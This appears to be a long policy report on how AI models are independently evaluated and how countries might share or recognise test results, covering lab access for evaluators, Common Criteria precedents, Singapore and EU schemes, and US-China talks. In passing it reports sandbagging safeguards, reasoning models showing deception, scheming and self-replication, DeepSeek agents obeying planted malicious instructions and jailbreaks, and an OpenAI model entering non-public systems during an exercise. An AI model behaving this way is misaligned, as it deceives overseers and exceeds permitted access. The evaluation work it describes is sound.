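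Protection from retaliation is probably the hardest condition to meet while access is voluntary, because a company can choose not to invite a critic back. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would depend less on the companies they test. Legal duties can help too. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice calls on developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access. A developer that follows the code cannot refuse all evaluators, though it can still influence which ones test its model.

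### Why access is not enough

The embedded evaluators are the closest thing yet to on-site inspectors. OpenAI's pilot includes METR and Goodfire, as well as six people from Apollo Research for four months. The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. None of the four organisations represents a government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

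More access would not settle the matter, since "access is not evidence", as Brookings warned in September. An evaluator may see everything and publish little, and a foreign government can use only what it receives. Three METR reviews from 2026 show how much the terms can vary. The first is the GPT-5.6 Sol test. The second, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's account of whether its models might act against its wishes. The third, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research.

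| Review | What METR could examine | The company's power over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Several versions of the model, its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | Approval of the whole post | Not stated |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October | Only the company's internal risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Anthropic on AI research, November | Extensive non-public data | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

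METR had the deepest access in the November review, which Anthropic also redacted the most. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That concern is reasonable, even from a safety point of view, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. METR was at least allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

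METR still disagreed with Anthropic after being given access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A published disagreement like this is better evidence of independence than a completed checklist. An allied government could go further by asking Anthropic to let a few cleared experts from the government's own AI institute read the redacted evidence, much as ISED suggests for sensitive test results.

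Evaluators also disagree about whether there is anything to verify yet. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make safety claims and evaluators try to confirm or refute them. Responding to the general enthusiasm for auditing, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly test. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so she wants the evidence itself to be public rather than filtered through experts' private judgement.

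Cotra is right about broad claims such as "this model is safe", but developers could already make narrower ones. A company could state that the tested and released models have the same hash, that every copy of the model working inside the company is monitored, or that it has published every outside test it commissioned. Inspectors could check such claims without first agreeing on how to measure the risk of losing control.

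## Can one country accept another's test results?

Even when outsiders can confirm that a test result is genuine, it usually has no official standing abroad. An Australian regulator might find a British report on a model convincing and still have to ask the developer for new evidence. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one jurisdiction accepts tests or certificates issued in another. Governments have such agreements for many products, but apparently not for advanced AI models.

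### How governments recognise security certificates

Computer security offers a close precedent. In 1998 Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to accept one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. About 30 countries now belong to the resulting agreement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. It works in four steps:

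1. Members share a standard, the Common Criteria. It tells developers how to state what protection a product offers, and tells testers how to check that claim.
2. An accreditation body confirms that a laboratory is competent. The laboratory tests the product, and a national certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate.
3. Other members accept the certificate, so the developer does not have to repeat the test in each country.
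4. Members check one another. Foreign experts watch a new certification body at work before its certificates count abroad, and reassess it periodically. Members try to settle disagreements by negotiation, then take them to a joint committee.

The American, Canadian and European governments each had their own criteria and spent about five years merging them before they signed the agreement. A member can still refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own law, for instance on protecting classified information. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them.

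In 2014 the members narrowed the agreement, partly to make results from different laboratories more comparable. They had been recognising certificates up to level 4 of the Common Criteria's seven levels of scrutiny. They now recognise them only up to level 2, unless the laboratory used a detailed profile that the members had agreed for that type of product. After sixteen years of practice, the members had decided that a general standard and accredited testers were not enough for the more demanding evaluations.

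### How far AI has got

| Step | Computer security | Advanced AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common standard | Common Criteria, with profiles for product types | Voluntary guidance from the Network; a proposed ISO/IEC standard |
| Competent testers | Accredited laboratories | National schemes such as Singapore's, and a voluntary checklist on independence |
| Acceptance | Members accept certificates up to an agreed level | No general agreement |
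| Mutual checks and disputes | Foreign assessors and a joint committee | Occasional joint tests, with no disputes procedure |

Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI systems. An ISO/IEC committee took it up in April 2026 at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China. The proposal builds on Singapore's own testing tools, so Singaporean testers would have a head start. But other countries can comment and vote on the standard, which they could not do if Singapore just offered them its toolkit.

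Laboratories that follow the same AI standard may still get different results. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, therefore suggest defining reproducibility as the stability of what a test measures, within stated limits, instead of requiring identical outputs. They also argue that a general AI standard cannot set useful pass marks, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose a general standard for methods, with separate profiles that set pass marks for each sector, similar to the approach Common Criteria members came to rely on.

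Governments could start by accepting one another's test data while still judging for themselves whether the results are acceptable. Chemical regulators already do this. Under a 1981 OECD decision, member countries must accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the tests followed agreed guidelines and laboratory practices, but each country decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. An AI equivalent would let Canada use the refusal rates Singapore measured for a model while applying its own threshold. This seems much more achievable than common certificates, since countries disagree about acceptable risk even when they agree on the measurements.

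### Mapping one framework onto another

The most common substitute for mutual recognition is a mapping between frameworks, often called a crosswalk. In October 2023, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and NIST published one that links AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* describes it as a guide to how adopting one framework can help a company meet the criteria of the other.

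A crosswalk is mostly a long table that matches one framework's requirements to another's. One row in NIST (2023) starts with the American requirement that an organisation have effective, transparent policies for managing AI risks. It lists 17 matching items from Singapore's AI Verify under nine headings, including transparency, security, fairness and human oversight. A Singaporean company that has documented those items can reuse much of the paperwork for an American customer.

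IMDA and NIST extended the work to generative AI in May 2025. According to AI Verify Foundation, the new mapping should make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* says that IMDA provided the mapping and that NIST staff review submissions before listing them. This review is useful because whoever writes a mapping has an interest in showing a close fit.

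But a crosswalk matches requirements rather than results, so it can show that both frameworks cover security testing without showing that the two countries would accept the same test or the same score. The American framework is also voluntary, and NIST does not issue certificates under it, so Singapore has no American certificate to recognise.

The link to ISO/IEC is somewhat stronger, because companies can obtain certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) maps the standard's clauses to AI Verify. For example, the clauses on AI roles and on reporting concerns correspond to three items on accountability and one on organisation. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened an accreditation programme for the standard in February 2025 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*).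 A foreign buyer can therefore get independent confirmation that a company has a proper system for managing AI. The certificate does not cover what the company's model can do, so a well-managed company could still release a dangerous model.

### Agreements between institutes

Some AI institutes also have direct agreements with each other. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 to develop common tests and exchange staff. Later that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In 2026 they published a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

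These agreements give each institute confidence in the other's staff and methods, much as visits by foreign experts do under the Common Criteria. But the memorandum does not oblige either government to accept a result that its own institute had no part in. It also does not help a third country, which gets only what the two institutes publish.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore has put more effort than most countries into finding competent testers. In February 2025, IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 users of generative AI with 16 testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation, the application had to be live or intended for release, and the tester could not belong to the organisation that had built or deployed it. The tester also had to run technical tests on the whole application, not just check its paperwork.

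The tests ran from March to May 2025 and covered ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five for outside users. Participants wanted standards for what to test and how. AI Verify Foundation reports that they also asked for an accreditation scheme to make testing more consistent.

The successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, began on 7 July 2025 and is open continuously, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Deployers and testers choose each other through commercial discussions, then have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, which the AI Verify Foundation publishes. By May 2026, the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors and 12 places. In one test, the testing firm Vulcan examined an internal chatbot at a Thai bank's technology arm, using Thai, English, a mixture of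 the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

Published case studies show a foreign buyer how testers approached a similar product. They are weaker evidence that a particular product is safe, because the deployer chooses its tester and both firms want a presentable report. The participants also volunteered, and companies whose chatbots behave badly may be less willing to take part.

Singapore has since started the accreditation scheme that participants wanted. The government announced it on 18 May 2026, and the AI Verify Foundation later launched it with a first batch of firms. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation lasts 12 months and applies only to a documented scope of testing. It does not guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe, and a test does not cover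 later changes to the product.

The scheme requires firms to commit to doing business in Singapore, which limits its use across borders. This is reasonable for a programme that aims to build a local industry, but a good laboratory in Nairobi with no plans to expand would need accreditation at home, and Singapore would then have to decide whether to recognise it. Britain is at an earlier stage. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was still exploring ways to support a high-quality market for outside assurance, according to its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

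### How European law uses standards

In the European Union, following a technical standard can help a company show that it complies with a law. The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that supports the law. National delegations draft it and vote on it, and consultants check how its clauses correspond to the law. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

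Bisconti and Galisai explain that this presumption shifts the burden of evidence without removing the duty to comply. A company that doesn't follow the standard can still obey the law, but it has to show that its own approach is adequate.

The AI standards are late. The Commission's original deadline was April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until that October. CEN and CENELEC then adopted a faster procedure to complete the main standards by the last quarter of 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, partly because companies had no standards to follow. Even a finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

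These standards cover high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models that worry governments most. For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a code of practice published in July 2025. Until a European standard exists, developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, although it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a standard would. Following the code is voluntary, but developers must still meet the legal duties behind it, which the AI Office gained the power to enforce with fines in August 2026.

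The code requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to test them with state-of-the-art methods, draw out each model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and guard against a model deliberately underperforming. Testers must have enough time, computing power and access. The developer must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none.

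Developers send the results to the AI Office in a detailed report and publish at most a summary. The office may soon hold some of the best evidence on leading models, but other governments will not automatically see it. Under the code, outside evaluators qualify on expertise and security rather than nationality, so a British firm's test could count as evidence in Europe without a treaty. The EU also has a legal route to mutual recognition for a different group of products, high-risk systems. The AI Act allows testing bodies in another country to do the work of European ones for these systems if the EU has an agreement with that country.

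### The American approach

The United States has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to test whether leading models can carry out cyber attacks, and the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, emphasises that the government invites developers to take part but does not compel them. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the government had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date.

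Some cyber tests have to stay secret, but that hardly justifies withholding the whole framework. A European official who does not know what an American test measures cannot judge whether that test meets the EU code.

Under a voluntary accord with the White House signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are also to set up internal safety teams and appoint external auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls should follow by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors have to check.

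Auditing a company's controls is also different from testing its models. An auditor might confirm that a company has a procedure for stopping a dangerous release without finding out whether a particular model is dangerous. If the government published the control standards, foreign regulators could compare them with the EU code, and a mapping like the one between Singapore and NIST would be fairly easy to write.

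### Three proposals for common rules

In September 2026, leaders and ministers jointly called for tighter control of the most advanced models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September, and the Dutch version a day later listed 21 countries. The leaders and ministers asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

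Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call. The signatories were therefore mostly countries that would depend on tests of other countries' models, so they have a strong interest in mandatory testing but little power to bring it about, except by restricting access to their own markets.

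Britain, France and Japan did sign a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) names nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Canada was the only member of the Network on both lists. The Paris signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository that could hold test results and red-teaming protocols. They cite the Hiroshima process among the foundations for this work.

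OpenAI published its own proposal on 21 September, two days before its chief executive spoke at the UN Security Council. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports, the company wants the United States to lead the work through its AI institute, together with institutes abroad and national industry bodies. The standards would cover three subjects:

- how to measure progress towards AI systems that develop their own successors, and how much research inside a company is already autonomous;
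- which automated research processes should trigger an immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

OpenAI wants the incident standards to cover both pre-release tests and real-world events, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026). This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because governments often cannot see what happens inside a company before release.

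| Question | September appeal | Paris declaration | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is testing before release mandatory? | Yes | Only as far as national authorities require | No |
| Who would evaluate models? | Qualified independent evaluators with sufficient access | Independent evaluators, where "appropriate and proportionate" | Not settled; the proposal concerns standards |
| Who would develop the standards? | Governments and regional bodies, and perhaps a new institution | Policymakers, researchers and developers | The American institute, with foreign institutes and industry |
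| What legal force would they have? | A matter for later agreements | National authorities would oversee compliance | Each government would decide |

The Paris declaration comes closest to the first stages of mutual recognition, because results in a common format are much easier for another government to use. But it sets no deadlines, and the developers' promise to support outside evaluation applies only where this is consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer could reasonably read that as permission to change nothing.

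### OpenAI's interest in the standards

OpenAI has a direct interest in its proposal. The standards it proposes "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", so a developer could still release a model that failed a test, unless a government had written the standard into law. OpenAI already works closely with the American institute that would lead the effort. Constantin's list of foreign institutes includes those of Germany and India, which do not belong to the Network. It omits the EU's AI Office, which has the strongest legal powers of any Network member.

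OpenAI is also a founder of the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, this will produce more reusable evidence and help institutions in different countries trust one another's work. Appia's other supporters include Google, Microsoft and Mastercard, according to the Linux Foundation, which hosts it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three developers are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

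The proposals could still be right, because developers know more than anyone else about how their models fail, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. OpenAI also says the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, and that developers of both open and closed models should take part.

Still, a standard can unintentionally favour those who wrote it. Suppose it required a developer to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous model. OpenAI could do this for models on its own servers, but a developer of open-weight models could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The Paris signatories avoided the problem by limiting the duty to operations within the developer's control. Small developers without lobbyists at the negotiations may not always get a similar limit.

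### Would recognition reward the weakest tester?

Mutual recognition creates a further danger, because developers can choose where to take the test. The imaginary test described earlier wrongly flags 5% of safe models and misses 10% of dangerous ones. Suppose four countries run it well, but testers in a fifth miss 40% of dangerous models. If developers chose among the five countries at random, testers would miss 16% of dangerous models on average. An official who was 50% confident that a model was safe before the test would be about 86% confident after it passed. But if the developers of dangerous models all chose the fifth country, while the developers of safe models still spread out evenly, a pass from the fifth country would justify only about 32% confidence. Passes from the other four would be reliable, but an official who had to treat all passes alike could be only about 70% confident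 in any of them.

Retesting a sample would help, mostly by exposing the weak testers. Suppose a country with good testers rechecks some of the models that others have passed, and its errors are independent of theirs. In the example where dangerous models go to the weak testers, about 63% of the models those testers pass would fail the second test, compared with about 13% if both tests were good and half the models were dangerous. Around ten rechecks would probably be enough to raise suspicion, although AI institutes may have only a handful of comparable models to recheck each year. To act on that suspicion, members would need a procedure for suspending recognition, which the Network does not have.

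The history of the Common Criteria partly supports the fear that a shared standard will settle at a low level, since members now recognise less demanding evaluations than they did before 2014, except where they have agreed detailed profiles. But a low shared level need not prevent some members from going further. A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise stricter evaluations among themselves for products such as smart cards. Members of an AI agreement could likewise accept each other's results on routine matters such as accuracy and keep the right to run their own tests for weapons knowledge.

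The agreement would have to state that right explicitly. If it required every member to accept every certificate, a country with strict tests could no longer protect itself from a lax one, and developers would have little reason to have their systems tested in the strict country. A minimum standard that leaves members free to ask for more is less convenient for companies, but much safer while testers still disagree about how to measure the most serious risks. It would also give countries that cannot run the tests themselves better evidence than the developer's own account, provided they can see the results and help decide whose testers to trust.

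## Could shared evaluations work between the United States and China?

Governments recognise each other's tests most easily when they already trust each other. The United States and China lack that trust, although they have the most to gain from credible information about each other's models. Since May 2026 they have agreed to talk about AI, and American officials have put testing on the agenda. Researchers in both countries have separately measured many of the same dangers, sometimes in each other's models. But there is no public sign that the two governments have run a test together or agreed on how to run one.

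### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Biden administration sent technical specialists to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips, according to Singer's (2026) Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, which covers Chinese AI policy, calls this an agreement and credits the Geneva talks with it in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in their Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*,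 point out that it was not a formal agreement and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave no details of its scope. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin. In September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

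Xi's state visit to Washington later that month led both governments to announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions nothing more specific. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement, however, kept the term "artificial intelligence". The militaries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications, but Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) treats that as a separate matter.

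In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews.com. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that China's public summary did not list pre-release checks and that neither government had announced a date for the November round.

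There seems to be no public record of the round taking place by early December. It may have happened privately, or officials may have counted the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November as part of it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of that meeting, reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions neither testing nor a round of the dialogue. Five days after the meeting, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the round as due in November.

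Bessent said the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account includes only Xi's general remark about human control. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further still, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" appears in neither the Chinese account nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks.

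The incident channel is more concrete, but it too lacks definitions. EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or what a government should do after an alert. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. Nobody has said whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese system would require a call to Beijing. A shared severity scale, like the one for nuclear accidents, would help settle such questions. Both governments would also have to accept each other's calls, which the Chinese military declined to do during the 2023 balloon crisis.

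### What researchers in Shanghai measured

The Geneva talks suffered partly because the two sides came to discuss different things. Singer argues that this has changed because China now invests more in AI safety, and he cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that has built its own tests for extreme risks.

In July 2025 the laboratory published results for a range of Chinese and American models on seven risks. For each risk it defined a yellow line, which a model crosses when it shows early signs of danger, and a red line, which a model crosses when it poses a risk the laboratory considers intolerable. No model crossed a red line. The table shows the findings for every risk except collusion between AI agents, alongside the framework that OpenAI had adopted that April.

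| Risk | Shanghai AI Laboratory's finding, July 2025 | Place in OpenAI's framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | No model crossed the yellow line | Main category |
| Uncontrolled AI research by AI | No model crossed the yellow line | Main category |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line | Main category |
| Self-replication | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line | Secondary category, for further research |
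| Deception and scheming | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line | Partly covered by secondary categories |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed the yellow line | Not tracked |

All three of OpenAI's main categories were on the Shanghai list, so the researchers largely agreed on what to worry about. Within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Shanghai researchers also all found that they could no longer be confident that leading models were safe with respect to biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

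According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the Shanghai results resembled his company's own. This is encouraging, but it is one executive's impression, and quite different tests can produce similar conclusions. The thresholds also differ. A yellow line is an early warning, whereas OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches its "High" threshold. If both organisations gave the same model the same score, one might only take note while the other held back the release.

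The findings on cyber attacks are now out of date. Singer notes that by May 2026, American models such as Claude Mythos had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to catch up soon. The Shanghai laboratory's February 2026 update added harder cyber scenarios but left out biology and chemistry. A comparison with American results would be most valuable in those two subjects, but they are also where any laboratory has the best reasons to publish little.

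### Testing a rival's models without it

The American government has tested Chinese models too. In September 2025, CAISI, as the American institute was then called, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It did not need DeepSeek's permission, because the company publishes its models' weights. Its main findings were these:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
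- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
- When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

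The second and third findings would be useful to any company thinking of building on DeepSeek, including a Chinese one. Chance cannot explain a gap between 94% and 8%, but part of it could come from the set-up, although that would not make 94% a good result. Three of the four American models were closed, and testers normally reach closed models through the developer's own service, which may add filters. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights gets the model without the filters on the company's website. A single attack may also suit one model better than another, so the 8% could understate how often a skilled attacker would succeed against the American models.

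The presentation probably harmed trust more than the method did. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. The evaluation also covered prices, downloads and political narratives, which have little to do with whether a model can help an attacker. A Chinese engineer could have accepted the jailbreak figure and still concluded that the report was partly an advertisement. Two months earlier, the Shanghai laboratory had tested American models without their developers' involvement, but it applied the same thresholds to every country's models and presented the results as research.

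Chinese commentators object to this kind of assessment in general terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views aisafetychina summarises, favours exchanging evaluation methods but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessment frameworks that the United States defines alone. An editorial in the state-owned China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supports dialogue but warns Washington against politicising technical questions. Neither was responding specifically to the DeepSeek tests, but those tests are a fair example of what Cai rejects, because an American agency chose the questions, marked the answers and published the results alongside a minister's boast.

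Testing a rival's model without its consent is still valuable because it is a form of verification. CAISI did not have to rely on DeepSeek's claims about its safeguards. DeepSeek can check CAISI's results by running the same attacks on its own model, provided CAISI describes them in enough detail. Without that detail, a measurement error could go uncorrected for years, as one did in American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests.

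A right of reply, like the one companies have in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, would be an inexpensive improvement. The American institute could send a Chinese developer its draft results and transcripts of harmless examples, then publish any reply alongside the final report. The developer might refuse to take part or use the reply for propaganda, but outsiders would still have the report and any reply, and could rerun the disputed tests on the public weights.

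This openness is mainly on the Chinese side. MacCarthy and Schonander note that China's models are almost all open-source, so American testers can usually download them. The most capable American models are closed. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and in July 2026 the US government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. Chinese officials could reasonably complain that the United States examines their models in detail while asking them to trust American models they can't test. The restriction may well be justified for a model that finds software flaws so easily, but it makes reciprocal testing of the most capable models unrealistic for now.

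### What the talks should cover

American and Chinese experts mostly want testing on the agenda, and they disagree mainly about what it should lead to.

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly about a short list of risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, and failures that could cripple critical infrastructure. The experts would compare testing protocols, red-teaming methods and ways to reduce the risks, but would not negotiate. Following a suggestion by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, each country would act "in parallel", adopting a test because it found it useful, not in return for a concession. Export controls, American pressure on open-source models and Chinese access to American models would be off the agenda.

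Singer makes a similar proposal but would limit the talks to extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. He compares the aim to crash-testing cars before sale, but admits the comparison is imperfect because developers update models and users discover new abilities after release. He also rejects any deal that would relax US chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments.

Two other Americans want the talks to produce limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis-management mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and similar matters. MacCarthy and Schonander report both views and reject them as too ambitious.

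The Chinese proposals that aisafetychina collected in May differ too. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic. She suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises based on risk scenarios, discussions of terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would go further and build on the 2024 nuclear statement with detailed risk assessments and mutually acceptable red lines for AI in nuclear command systems. Cai insists on reciprocity and on including developing countries. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system.

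| Proposal | Where testing comes in | Should the talks produce limits? |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Exchange of protocols on a short list of risks | No, or only after trust has grown |
| Singer | First topic, for extreme risks only | Shared guardrails against misuse, but no deal over chips |
| McGuire | Part of wider safety agreements | Yes, for both countries |
| Triolo | Technical support for crisis management | Yes, red lines for some uses |
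| Xiao | Exchanges on evaluation, exercises and terminology | Not a sweeping framework |
| Sun | Shared frameworks for assessing risks | Yes, red lines in nuclear command |
| Cai | Reciprocal exchange of evaluation methods | Yes, shared guardrails on high-risk issues |
| Abiri | Within a discussion of duties before release | Discussion of what developers must do |

Those who want red lines and those who want only technical exchange could both start by developing tests that the two countries accept, because without such tests nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a red line. But an exchange that doesn't have to produce anything could easily turn into a series of presentations. A modest goal would be a written protocol that both countries have tried out, and outsiders could see whether the talks had produced one.

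Keeping the talks separate from bargaining will be hard. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who discussed AI in September, also lead their countries' trade negotiations, and the Chinese commerce ministry places the AI dialogue under the trade consultations. Even technical cooperation involves some bargaining, such as over whose questions to use. Cai's demand for reciprocity means an exchange of equal value, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each side should act regardless of what the other does.

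The choice of delegates matters for the same reason. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's top leadership group. They want the United States to match his seniority but also bring technical experts. A senior politician can authorise a pilot that staff at a testing institute may not dare to propose by themselves. People who know why a token limit can change a score should then write the protocol. On the American side, that means CAISI staff. China has a looser arrangement of laboratories and the association CnAISDA, so it would first have to decide who could speak for its testers.

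### Testing in parallel or together

Sheehan uses "parallel" to describe how governments should make decisions. Parallel testing is more specific. Two institutes follow the same protocol on their own computers and compare results. In joint testing, a mixed team works on the same model, shares its logs and settles problems as they arise. Parallel testing has two forms, which differ greatly in what they can prove.

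| | Each side tests its own closed models | Both sides test the same open-weight models | A mixed team tests one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they share | Protocol and results | Protocol, results and selected logs | Protocol, results and full logs |
| Can the other side check the result? | No | Yes, by repeating the test | Yes, while it runs |
| Risk to secrets | Low | Low if the questions are harmless | High for closed models or dangerous subjects |
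| Main weakness | Depends on good faith | Leaves out the strongest closed models | Needs access, visas and political approval |

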